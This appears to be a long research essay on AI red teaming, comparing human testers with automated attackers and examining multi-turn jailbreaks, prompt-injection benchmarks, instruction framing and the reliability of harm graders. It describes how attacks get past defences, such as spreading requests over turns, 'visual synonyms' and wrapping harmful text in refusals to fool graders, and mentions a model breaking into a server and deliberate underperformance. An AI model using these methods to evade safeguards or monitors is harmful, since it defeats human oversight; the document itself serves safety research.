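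Attacks on AI models leave more room for configural reasoning than hiring does, because an attack that works in one setting may be useless in another. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, had language models attack each other in 21 scenarios. In one, the target had to protect an earlier user's password. In another, it had to apply a score threshold to a conference paper whose author had supplied forged review scores. The table gives the share of 60 contests that the attacker, Claude Opus 4.6, won against each target, with up to 15 tries per contest.

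| Target | Reveals the password | Accepts the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 78% |

A formula that adds a score for the target to a score for the scenario fails here. The best such formula predicts that Gemini will reveal the password 54 per cent of the time and Opus 36 per cent, but Opus revealed it three times as often as Gemini. The researchers chose to repeat these scenarios after seeing large gaps in a first round, so most scenarios probably show weaker reversals.

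Defences can interact with attacks in the same way. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the target to trust the main part of its material over later additions that contradicted it. Acceptance of the paper fell from 13 of 45 contests to none, but the password leaked in 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

Successful attacks also generally worked better against the models they were written for. When researchers replayed them, 62 successful message sequences worked in 67 per cent of trials against the original target and in 12 per cent against the other two models. Transfer also depended on the direction. Sequences that had worked against GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 72 per cent of trials, but those that had worked against Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 5 per cent.

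The order of messages in a conversation matters. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages that may each look harmless, and the model's earlier answers make it less likely to refuse later. A safeguard that scores each message separately and adds up the scores can miss the request.

None of this necessarily favours people. The classic studies compared experts with weighted sums, whereas a language model that writes attacks can respond to a whole scenario at once and has learned from human writing which messages suit which situations. A program can also find a combination by trial and error without understanding it. This is practical if an attack needs two particular features out of ten, because there are only 45 pairs to try. If it needs five out of 30, there are 142,506 combinations, and the program needs some way to judge which ones make sense.

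### Were people or extra turns responsible?

The best-known evidence for human skill in conversation comes from *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), in which experienced testers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. In the paper's summary, people had a success rate above 70 per cent against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. The table gives the share of 240 harmful requests for which an attack succeeded.

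| Defence | People | Best single program | Any of the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The summary fits LAT and CYGNET best. People scored well below 70 per cent against RR, and programs scored well above single digits against DERTA. The zeros for CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which may have used different settings, so Li and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human figure.

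People won against every defence, but they had several advantages. They could hold a conversation, while every program had to succeed with a single message. Of the successful human attacks, 91.6 per cent took more than one turn. Up to three testers worked on each request, each with 30 minutes and no limit on messages, and they could change how random the model's replies were. Unlike the testers, two of the programs had access to the model's internal calculations. Li and colleagues say that the results do not show that human red teaming is superior.

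Lenient grading does not explain the gap between the testers and the programs. Human reviewers checked the testers' successes, and GPT-4o then rejected 6 to 12 per cent of those the reviewers had approved. A program's attack counted if GPT-4o and one human reviewer agreed that it had succeeded.

The testers' comments suggest that they adapted their attacks to each target. One tester had relied heavily on one tactic against CYGNET, found that LAT was nearly immune to it, and switched to another. Testers also noticed that a single refusal could spoil the rest of a conversation with RR, so they had to proceed more carefully or start again. A program that sees the replies can learn such things too, but only some of the programs in the study adjusted their attacks this way.

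Li and colleagues also left out the most relevant rival, Crescendo, because its code was not yet public. Microsoft researchers had described this program, which gradually leads a conversation towards a harmful answer, in April 2024. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites success rates for Crescendo of 98 per cent against GPT-4 and 100 per cent against Gemini Pro on a different set of requests. The figures show that conversational attacks did not require a person, but not that Crescendo would have matched the testers in Li's study, because these models lacked the special defences used there.

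Conversation may matter more for finding an attack than for delivering it. Ha and colleagues condensed the testers' successful conversations into single messages, which succeeded in 70.6 to 95.9 per cent of cases against four other models. But their main comparison with the original conversations uses the best of three condensed versions, which gives the single messages extra tries. *MultiBreak* (2026) provides evidence against the idea, since its conversations exposed more failures than single messages with the same harmful aims, at one attempt each. A separate program wrote the single messages, though, so the difference may partly reflect how they were written.

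### Tries, memory and conversation

The benchmark by Jain and colleagues separates some of these influences. Three models attacked and defended in every pairing, for a total of 945 contests. On the first try, attackers won between 0 and 1 per cent of contests, depending on the defender. With up to 15 tries, they won 7.9 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5 per cent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

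These gains come from repeated tries with feedback. The attacker remembered its earlier tries and saw the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender started afresh on every try, so it is wrong to describe these as gains from a longer conversation, as people sometimes do.

Repetition alone explains less than half of the rise in success over 15 tries. Across all the contests, 0.3 per cent of first tries succeeded. If each later try had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have won about 4.7 per cent of contests within 15 tries, but they won 11.4 per cent. In a direct test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier tries and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without this history won none of 36 with the same number of tries. The history may help partly by letting attackers avoid repeating themselves.

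History was much more useful to one attacker than to the other. In the published counts, Opus won 11 of its 18 contests with history, and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18. Across all contests, where both had 15 tries and the same kind of feedback, Opus won 17 per cent and GPT-5.4 5 per cent. Jain and colleagues note that attacker models sometimes refuse to attack, so the attacker's ability or willingness evidently matters too. People may therefore find some attacks only because they are willing to try them.

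A real conversation can even help the defender. In another test, the attacker won 57 per cent of 54 contests when the defender forgot each attempt but 31 per cent when it remembered them, perhaps because memory let the defender recognise repeated tricks. Most of the fall came from one of the three scenarios, in which the target was extracting tasks from meeting notes and the attacker's wins dropped from 13 of 18 to one. Wins fell from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and did not change in the paper scenario.

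*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of programs in real conversations. It compared five automated methods, including Crescendo, on 159 harmful requests. It fixed the number of turns, retries and overall strategies each method could use, and applied the same judges to all. These controls changed the ranking considerably, because much of some methods' apparent advantage had come from a larger search budget.

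The researchers then swapped parts of the methods one at a time. The part that writes the messages accounted for most of the remaining differences. The parts that revise a failed message or decide when to retry or start again made a moderate difference. Repeatedly sampling conversations from one fixed strategy could do about as well as generating many strategies, which suggests that some of the apparent creativity in these programs is repetition with variation.

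A combination of the best parts of two attack methods, Crescendo and XTeaming, beat both of them on 19 of 21 target models. Of the five methods, only these two write each message after seeing the previous reply, while the other three plan the conversation in advance. That fits the idea that reading the context helps, but the two methods also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Where automation still lagged in 2026

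GPT-Red, the strongest published attacker, had a gap in this area. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that it is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at prompt injections in images, and that OpenAI will rely on human testers to cover both. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* adds that human testers keep catching things GPT-Red misses. Neither article gives a success rate for these attacks, so the size of the gap is unclear.

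GPT-Red's lighter training on conversations and images may explain the gap, and Wallace and colleagues plan to add more of this training. It did include some jailbreak tasks in which GPT-Red steered a conversation over several turns before making the harmful request, and image tasks in which it used OpenAI's image generator. In one example, it produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a false web address. An image attack has to look natural, keep the information the user needs and still influence the target, so it may depend heavily on how its parts fit together.

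*MT-JailBench* shows that other programs were already holding adaptive conversations by then, so GPT-Red's weakness is poor evidence that long conversations require people. That weakness came from limited training, so the gap could close quickly.

Programs also improved on tasks with many steps. Kang and colleagues found that criticism from the failed session outperformed an outside critic by 5.9 percentage points over all tasks, and by 22.3 points in office-workflow tasks where the user gave the harmful instruction directly. They suggest that an outside critic has difficulty reconstructing a long chain of actions. If they are right, a program that seems bad at interpreting context may simply have been given too little of it.

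### An experiment to isolate configural skill

The published comparisons do not separate skill at recognizing patterns from the effects of having more turns, information or tries. Even Mulla and colleagues' remark that people keep an advantage in some creative Crucible challenges relies on solving times that are hard to trust. A cleaner test would ask people and programs to predict which attacks will work before they write any.

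Organisers could prepare 200 attacks by combining five framings, eight scenarios and five orders of presentation, and run each attack 50 times to estimate its success rate. Experts and language models would see the same descriptions and predict each attack's success rate, without querying the target or learning any results. They would judge some attacks twice to measure their consistency. The organisers would then fit an additive formula to the success rates and another to each judge's predictions, and calculate C.

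Everyone in this test has the same information and the same number of turns and tries. A judge with a clearly positive C has understood something about how framing, scenario and order combine. With 200 attacks, a measured C of 0.31 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.43. With 48 attacks, the interval would be about 0.03 to 0.55, which is too wide to be of much use. The scenarios would have to be new, because a judge could otherwise score well by remembering published results instead of reasoning.

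A second experiment would test whether this skill helps people write attacks. Organisers would randomly assign people and programs to one of four conditions: a continuing conversation or a fresh session for each try, with the target's replies either visible or hidden. Each person or program would get 15 tries at each scenario. If people did better than programs only in continuing conversations, the likely reason would be the multiple turns. If their advantage disappeared when replies were hidden, people would be better at using feedback. If it remained in all four conditions, that would suggest people have better first ideas. The organisers could also check whether the people with the highest C in the first experiment wrote the best attacks.

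The programs should include one trained to attack, since an ordinary model may fail because it refuses. When Kang and colleagues had the session under attack write the next attack itself, success fell from 63.2 to 46.2 per cent, even though the same session provided the diagnosis either way. Refusals rose from 13.9 to 47.8 per cent of tasks. A comparison with a program that often refuses would credit people with insight when their main advantage was their willingness to write attacks.

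## Noticing new attacks and new harms

The studies described so far used only cues that somebody had thought to include, but an expert may also notice a fact that is on nobody's list. In Meehl's best-known example, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he is very likely to go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. It has no cue for broken legs because they are too rare to matter in most past cases. Psychologists call such a rare, decisive fact a broken-leg case.

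### Too many exceptions

Meehl agreed that a person should override the formula when the leg really is broken. Many clinicians took this as a reason to override formulas whenever a case seemed special. In a 1989 article in *Science*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl replied that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, so their changes introduce more errors than they correct.

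Suppose a formula predicts a yes-or-no outcome in 1,000 cases. In 990 ordinary cases it is right 90 per cent of the time, which makes 891 correct predictions. In the other ten, a rare fact makes it wrong. An expert reviews the predictions and reverses any that look mistaken. The expert catches eight of the ten exceptions but also reverses 50 ordinary predictions, of which 45 were right and five were wrong. The change in the number of correct predictions is

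8 − 45 + 5 = −32,

so the total falls from 891 to 859.

This expert is skilled, catching 80 per cent of the exceptions and wrongly suspecting only about 5 per cent of the ordinary cases. The overrides still do harm because ordinary cases outnumber exceptions by 99 to 1. To break even, the expert could reverse at most ten ordinary predictions.

The same skill would improve accuracy overall if exceptions were more common. If 100 of the 1,000 cases were exceptions, the expert would correct 80 predictions among them, with a net loss of about 36 correct predictions among the ordinary cases. Exceptions may well be common in red teaming, because attackers look for outputs that a grading rule misjudges and can produce many more once they find one.

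The example also treats all errors as equally bad. The expert gets 40 more ordinary cases wrong and eight more exceptions right, which is better overall if missing an exception is more than five times as bad as an ordinary mistake. That could easily be true if the exception is a flaw that should have stopped a release.

Only a few experiments have tested whether experts override too often. Dawes and colleagues describe one from 1986, in which researchers told people that, when two baseball players were candidates for a certain annual award, the one whose team had finished higher had won 70 per cent of the time. Following this rule every time would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because it used the rule less often, even though some of its members may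 have remembered who won.

Goldberg found the same with clinicians in 1968. Even after he gave them his simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis, their judgments were less accurate than the rule. Dawes and colleagues regret that researchers have studied so few settings, and neither of these tasks resembles grading the output of an AI model.

Memory may explain some of the excess. Dawes and colleagues point out that people looking back from an outcome can usually find an apparent cause, but seldom look for cases where the same thing led to a different outcome. A tester might remember that a model gave dangerous advice after a sympathetic opening, and forget the many times it did not. The next sympathetic opening then seems to justify an override, as a broken leg would. A broken leg is a much better reason, because anyone can check it and its effect hardly varies.

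### Why search forgives bad hunches

The expert who did harm by overriding the formula could be very useful in a search for attacks. Suppose the 1,000 cases are now possible attacks, and only ten work. The expert picks 58 to try, including eight that work. Picking 58 at random would find 0.58 working attacks on average, so the expert's hunches are about 14 times as productive as chance. The 50 wrong hunches use up 50 attempts but don't undo any of the successes.

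If each of those attempts took ten minutes, at the $139 an hour that experts cost in *Render Before Reading*, the eight successes would cost about $1,340, or $168 each. Hunches are most valuable when trying every attack is too expensive, because a program that could try all 1,000 for less than the expert costs would find all ten and make the expert unnecessary.

A tester with a hunch that an attack might work can try it, and a wrong hunch does little harm as long as someone grades the result correctly. It is riskier for a tester to overrule the grading rule on a hunch that a harmless-looking output is dangerous, because a mistaken grade can lead a developer to fix the wrong thing or release an unsafe model. A red team can therefore let experts follow weak hunches when searching for attacks but ask for strong reasons before they overrule a grade.

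A bad hunch about where to search can also waste far more than one attempt. If the organisers of an exercise wrongly decide that a model's main danger is political misinformation, every tester may spend weeks on it.

### New wording

Claims that people are more creative than programs can refer to three kinds of novelty. A new wording is a known trick put in different words. A new strategy is a trick that nobody has described. A new kind of harm is a failure that nobody has listed, and it may appear without any trick.

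Programs can easily produce new wordings of an attack, and a new wording is often sufficient to get past a model's defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* compared its evolutionary search with one fixed attack text from a public benchmark. Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed text never worked, and the search succeeded in 75 per cent of cases. Against MetaSecAlign, a version of an open Llama model with extra training against prompt injection, the fixed text worked in 5 per cent of cases and the search in 96 per cent. Some of this gain came from repetition, because the search could query the model up to 800 times per case.

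The search tried different languages, formats, encodings and disguises without anyone suggesting them. The researchers noticed no completely new strategy among its attacks "at a glance". A glance could miss one, since a reader who knows the usual strategies may mistake an unfamiliar attack for a familiar one. But the researchers also saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without defences based on added instructions, so old strategies in new words were enough to get past those defences.

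Even a familiar strategy may need adapting to a particular defence. When the researchers told the program exactly how one defence worked, it quickly found a strategy to fit, which they call "conditional". Fitting a strategy to a defence that has been described takes more than rewording, but it falls short of finding an approach that nobody had thought of.

### New strategies

The history of computer security gives mixed evidence on whether people or programs are better at finding new attacks. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, people still devise most new attacks on ordinary computer systems, except simple searches such as guessing passwords. Against programs that recognise images, simple algorithms written by people broke defences far more reliably than people could by hand. In October 2025 the researchers thought language models were more like ordinary computer systems, because experts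 kept finding attacks where programs had failed.

GPT-Red weakened that case the following year. It found a class of prompt injection that Wallace and colleagues call "fake chain-of-thought" and say was new when they discovered it. They add that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell independently discovered the same attack in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). In one test, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of these attacks, while GPT-5.6, which had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9 per cent.

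In OpenAI's smaller experiments, simpler attacks appeared early in training and attacks of this class appeared only later. A plausible reason is that the defender learned to resist the simple attacks, so the attacker had to find others. The program in *The Attacker Moves Second* had much less need to find new attacks, because its targets did not learn from its attacks and it often succeeded within a few dozen queries. This may explain why it found no new strategies.

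People find new strategies too. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of OpenAI's DALL·E image generators got past the defences against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", requests for something that merely looks like a forbidden subject. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

Examples like these show that both people and programs can find new strategies, but not how often either does. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to count. Their program searched an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, for failures in six categories, such as leaking data, misusing tools and deliberately underperforming. It found 47 failures, 12 of which the researchers classed as novel. Three human experts found 12 failures in all. Unlike the contests over fixed scenarios, this comparison gave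 both sides the same query budget, but it counted separate findings rather than scenarios broken.

Wei and colleagues measured novelty by how far a finding was from the examples they had started with, from public benchmarks and from known families of attack, so an unusual wording could count as novel without being a new strategy. When they doubled the limit on attacks from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of failures rose from 47 to 49 and the number of novel ones stayed at 12.

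The paper also gives two conflicting sets of results for what appears to be the same design, the full program without its evolutionary step. One table lists 35 failures, seven of them novel, and another lists 42 failures, 11 of them novel. That difference is as large as some of the effects the researchers attribute to parts of their program, so the count of 12 is weak evidence about how inventive programs are.

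### New kinds of harm

GPT-Red's new class of attack served goals that people had already chosen, which were to make a model leak data or run a command. Testers made a different sort of discovery when they found that GPT-4o imitated users' voices, because it did so without anyone having to attack it.

A program would have found the model replying in the user's voice only if its score measured that. A grader given only a transcript would have missed it, since the words could be harmless. So would one that checked the audio for forbidden sounds, such as threats or copyrighted songs. A program could easily have checked whether the voice in the reply matched the user's, but only after someone had thought that it might.

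Ahmad and colleagues describe conditions that make such discoveries more likely. When OpenAI wants to learn about new risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. It may also give them an early version of the model, without safeguards that could hide a problem. A normal chat window encourages more exploration than a form that takes testers through fixed tasks. Ahmad and colleagues consider outside testers most useful where no reliable benchmark exists and nobody yet knows what a good one would measure.

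The GPT-4o case does not prove that people are better at finding unlisted harms. It is a single success that OpenAI chose to report, and the paper does not compare it with an automated search of the same speech mode. The paper also does not report how many hours testers spent without finding anything new, which readers would need to know to estimate how likely another group of testers would be to notice the next unlisted harm.

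A fixed list of categories can also cause a new harm to be recorded as a known one. In one case that Wei and colleagues classed as a data leak, the model produced personal details that looked real but seem to have been invented. Invented details can mislead people or help a fraudster, but they do not expose anyone's private records, and preventing them requires different measures. The program had only six categories, so it reported the details as another leak, and a human reviewer limited to the same categories might have done so too.

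### How instructions limit what an exercise finds

Whoever writes a red team's instructions decides much of what it will look for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how much this matters. In psychology, the framing effect is the finding that people may choose differently when the same problem is worded differently.

The researchers first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that relied on programs. They found that the instructions or surrounding rules differed in 13 ways, including length, time limits and the expertise required. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others listed categories of harm with criteria for each. Two teams could therefore test the same system for the same general danger under almost entirely different instructions. Some published reports did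 not describe the instructions.

Feffer and colleagues then ran an experiment in which only the instructions varied. They took five real sets of instructions that organisations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three harms: physical harm, psychological harm, or harm to people's control over their own decisions ("autonomy harm"). It named each harm at three levels of detail, for example physical harm in general, loss of life, and one specific way of causing death.

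This produced 45 sets of instructions. A small open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each set and improved them with an existing automated method. The researchers tried each attack against five open models, for 22,500 simulated attacks. Another language model graded the 20,812 usable responses. The table gives the success rate per attack.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
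|---|---|
| Harm named broadly | 18.3% |
| Harm named at the middle level | 16.1% |
| Harm named in detail | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions of harm | 18.7% |

The partial recovery at the highest level of detail came entirely from psychological harm, where success fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. For the other two harms, success fell with each increase in detail. For example, when the attacker sought physical harm from GLM-5.2, the largest target, success fell from 13.9 per cent with broad instructions to about 5 per cent with either more specific kind. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a notorious danger leads to attacks that a well-guarded model easily detects, while a broad request leaves the attacker free to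 try other attacks.

The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker because the researchers kept these features as they were in the five original texts instead of adding or removing them. A text with examples also differs from one without them in tone, structure and much else, and five texts are too few to separate their effects. Length has a similar problem. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the analysis adjusted for the other features and for the target.

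All these effects are modest. Feffer and colleagues estimate that a typical change in the named harm multiplies the odds of success by 1.24, and a typical change of target model by 1.31. If an attack starts with a 17 per cent chance of success, the first change would raise it to about 20 per cent and the second to about 21 per cent. Both estimates are rough because they come from only three harms and five models. The four features in the table explained about 6 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the harm, the original text and the target raised this to about 10 per cent. But the main patterns reappeared when the researchers used a stronger, unnamed model as the attacker and as a target.

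Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers depends more on its design than on what testers discover. Instructions limit which harms can surface, so a clean result is little evidence about harms that the instructions left out. They also conclude that people still have a large influence when attacks are automated, because a person writes the program's starting instructions. They want red teams to publish or at least describe those instructions, since a success rate is otherwise hard to interpret.

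The conclusion about limits is sensible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The researchers told the attacking model to follow its instructions carefully, and the grader rated how far each response complied with a harmful request, so a response that revealed an unrelated problem would not have counted. The experiment therefore shows that instructions change how often a program succeeds at its assigned task. The program's fixed goal, and a grader that checks only for that goal, limit what it can discover.

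Human testers might stick less closely to an assigned topic than automated ones. The experiment had no human participants, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace studies of people. A bored or curious tester may wander from the topic and find something important. But prizes, deadlines and report forms discourage wandering, and a tester who is paid for each leaked password has little reason to report that the model sounded strange. An organiser who wants to find unlisted harms can reserve some time for free exploration and pay for reports that fit no category.

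### Automated auditors with open-ended goals

A developer could also give a program an open-ended goal, such as finding anything worrying in a model's behaviour. The programs described above all had set goals or categories, so their results cannot settle whether a program with an open-ended goal would find harms nobody had listed.

The main difficulty in automating the search for new harms is scoring the results. A program that searches for a leaked password can check whether the password appeared, but one that searches for anything worrying needs a judge that can recognise a problem without being given a description of it. A language model might manage this to some extent, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing about harm. It could flag strange replies much as a reader would, but it might also flag many harmless ones.

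Suppose such an auditor reads 100,000 conversations, ten of which contain a new kind of harm. It flags eight of the ten, along with 1 per cent of the harmless conversations. That makes about 1,008 flags, of which fewer than one in 100 is correct. The flags would be useless as final judgements, but they could still tell a person which conversations to check. At five minutes each, checking the flagged conversations would take 84 hours, while reading all 100,000 would take more than 8,000.

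To compare automated auditors with people, organisers would need harms that they know about but neither group does. They could train several models to have unusual flaws, unlike any in public lists, and give people and programs the same access and working time. Half of each group would be asked to look for any harm, and the other half would get a list of harms that omitted the planted flaws. A panel would then decide which planted flaws each report identified, without knowing who had written it. If people with the list still found many of the planted flaws and programs with the list did not, that would mean instructions limit programs more than people. If both groups did well only without the list, the instructions would matter more than whether the tester was a person or a program.

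Planted flaws may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones, so records of real incidents would be a useful check. For each incident, a developer would need to record whether a person, an automated monitor or an outsider noticed it first, and what the monitor was looking for. If a model breaks into a stranger's server during a security test, a monitor that watches for forbidden connections can catch the break-in because it was set up to detect that kind of harm. An engineer who finds the break-in after wondering why the test is taking so long has noticed a harm that nobody asked them to look for. Even good records would leave out incidents that both people and monitors missed, and would make monitors look better than people because monitors run all the time.

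## Judging whether an output is harmful

Judging a suspicious output is the part of red teaming closest to Meehl's question, because an expert and a fixed rule can work from the same text, and each must combine the evidence in it into a verdict or a severity score.

However, Meehl could check predictions against what happened, such as whether a parolee reoffended. Researchers seldom learn what someone would have done with a model's dangerous answer, so they usually measure a grader against the majority verdict of a few people. If the majority is wrong and the grader is right, they count the grader's verdict as an error.

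### Kinds of grader

| Grader | What it uses | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic check | A log of actions, or exact words in a reply | Misses any harm that its rules do not describe |
| Written rubric, applied by a person or a model | The output and a list of criteria | Leaves out what its writers did not foresee |
| Trained classifier | The request and output, after training on labelled examples | Does worse on text unlike its examples |
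| Language model with grading instructions | The request, output and instructions | May react to tone instead of content |
| Lay annotator | The same text and written guidelines | Often cannot tell whether technical content would work |
| Domain expert | The same text and professional knowledge | Is expensive, and may apply different standards from other experts |

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, a program checked the agent's action and a language model checked its reply. The model scored each reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, always including concealment, and every score had to be above 7 for the attack to succeed. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both graders, seven used only the program and two used only the model.

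A program can check whether the action occurred because the log shows whether it did. No list of phrases could reliably determine whether a reply would leave a user unaware of the attack, so that judgement requires reading the reply. The organisers removed the attack's text from what the grading model read, which also keeps that model from following instructions in the attack. They based the pass mark of 7 on earlier competitions and did not test it on this one, so some borderline verdicts may depend on an arbitrary cutoff.

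Keyword rules have trouble with harm that a reply only implies. Wei and colleagues therefore added a comparison of meaning, but their results conflict on whether it helps. One table shows accuracy falling from 89 to 76 per cent when the comparison is removed, while another shows accuracy falling from 88 to 76 per cent when it is added.

The severity score is a weighted average of experts' ratings, from 1 to 10, of a finding's severity, breadth, novelty and reproducibility. Severity has a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. A finding rated 10 for severity and 2 for everything else scores 5.2, while one rated 6 for severity and 9 for everything else scores 7.8. Only the second passes the threshold of 7 for "high severity". Because novelty counts toward the score, it partly measures how interesting a finding is to researchers. A team that wants to know how much harm an output could do should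 leave novelty out.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be misleading when most outputs are harmless, because two graders who nearly always answer "harmless" will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe),

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader chooses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

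*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had two language models grade whether the target had complied unsafely in the same 250 responses. They agreed on 95.2 per cent of the responses. But each model flagged only about 8 per cent, and two graders flagging at random at that rate would agree 85 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67, which is good but less impressive than the raw agreement rate.

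The researchers also compared one of the models with a human annotator on 185 responses and found a kappa of 0.86. This does not show that the model agreed better with a person than with the other model, because the sample for the human check deliberately included more unsafe responses. For the same rate of disagreement, kappa is higher when safe and unsafe verdicts are more evenly balanced.

In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two mental-health experts judged 100 counselling dialogues. The model agreed with the experts on 78 to 87 per cent of them, which the paper calls strong alignment. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33 to 0.39. Most of the dialogues were harmful, so chance alone would have produced agreement on roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of them.

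Disagreement about whether an attack succeeded is an old problem in red teaming, and it was common in Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker study. That result is now mainly of historical interest, since newer studies use more detailed criteria and much more capable model graders.

### Model graders against human verdicts

The choice of grader can change an attack success rate more than the choice of attack. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four automated graders on 596 responses that three people had labelled. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also labelled harmful. Recall is the share of responses labelled harmful by people that the grader also flagged. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the share of responses that each grader would count as successful attacks.

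| Grader | Precision | Recall | Success rate per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Gao recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the grader's precision. This works for the classifier, whose 53 per cent becomes 44, but it leaves Qwen2.5-7B at 8 per cent because that model's main fault is missing harm. The full correction also divides by recall:

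true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

For Qwen2.5-7B, 8.4 × 0.94 / 0.174 gives 45 per cent, as expected. The correction helps with new outputs only if the grader's error rates on them are the same.

The comparison probably favours the classifier, because the responses came from the set its developers had used to validate it. The three language models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. More capable models did better in *Chain of Risk* (2026), which compared Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with three people on 80 samples. On a five-point severity scale, the models gave final answers exactly the same score as a person 86.7 per cent of the time. On every measure, they agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with each other.

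Model graders can also work outside English. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers and a model judged whether responses were safe using the same guidelines. Their agreement was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, but lower on a finer scale.

Automated graders do much worse on outputs that attacks have already selected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected 6,642 responses that an automated grader had flagged as harmful. People judged only 1,437 of them (22 per cent) harmful. (The paper's text accidentally swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Some of the attacks sample thousands of responses to one request, so the grader's mistakes accumulate.

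The researchers tested four other graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the graders did only slightly better than chance. They would have done better on a full set of outputs, because the subset left out everything the first grader had judged harmless, including most of the plain refusals. But this is still a serious failure, because a red team cares most about the outputs a grader has flagged. The same kind of grader can do very well in a validation study and poorly in an attack because attacks can produce garbled or unusual text that the validation examples did not include.

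*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. A violent passage often contains violent words, whereas bad financial advice can look much like good advice. The paper also found that different models gave conflicting verdicts on the same text.

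Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. In *CART*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) had six language models review 282 verdicts by a seventh, and the reviewers agreed with 98.9 per cent of them. But the reviewers saw the original verdicts, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The reviewers accepted the full judgment, including its reasoning, 97.5 per cent of the time overall, but 89.7 per cent of the time when the question was whether the target had expressed suitable uncertainty.

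### When people correct graders, and when they need correcting

*The Attacker Moves Second* used people to catch both false successes and successful attacks that automated scoring had missed. The researchers' manual check of their automated attacks could find only false successes. In their human competition, a program decided whether an agent had carried out the attacker's task. The paper reports that this program sometimes made mistakes even though it followed exact rules, so human judges ruled on appeals. The appeals would mainly have found attacks that the program had wrongly rejected, because participants had no reason to appeal against their own successes.

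The surface features that mislead models can also mislead people. Gao put harmless text, such as a polite refusal, around harmful responses without changing the harmful part. The three language models reversed 57 to 100 per cent of their correct verdicts in response to at least one such addition. Two annotators independently checked 80 of the altered responses and agreed on 75. A review found harmful content in all five disputed cases, and in two the refusal had misled one of the annotators. People were much harder to mislead than the models, but a second reader was still useful.

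### Where specialist knowledge changes the verdict

A lay reader can usually tell whether a model tried to help with a harmful request, but it can take a specialist to tell whether the help would work. *A Coin Flip for Safety* asked its annotators to judge only intent and compliance, so malicious code that would not run still counted as harmful. It also cites earlier research which found that a large fraction of apparently successful jailbreaks produced content that was invented or useless in practice.

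The difference between complying with a harmful request and giving useful help matters most in fields such as biology. A biologist may recognise that a frightening laboratory procedure could not work, or that a dull answer supplies a step a novice could not have found. Grading for compliance would overstate the danger of the first answer and might miss the danger of the second. Lay graders can check whether a model follows its developer's refusal policy, but a biologist is needed to judge how much the model helps an attacker.

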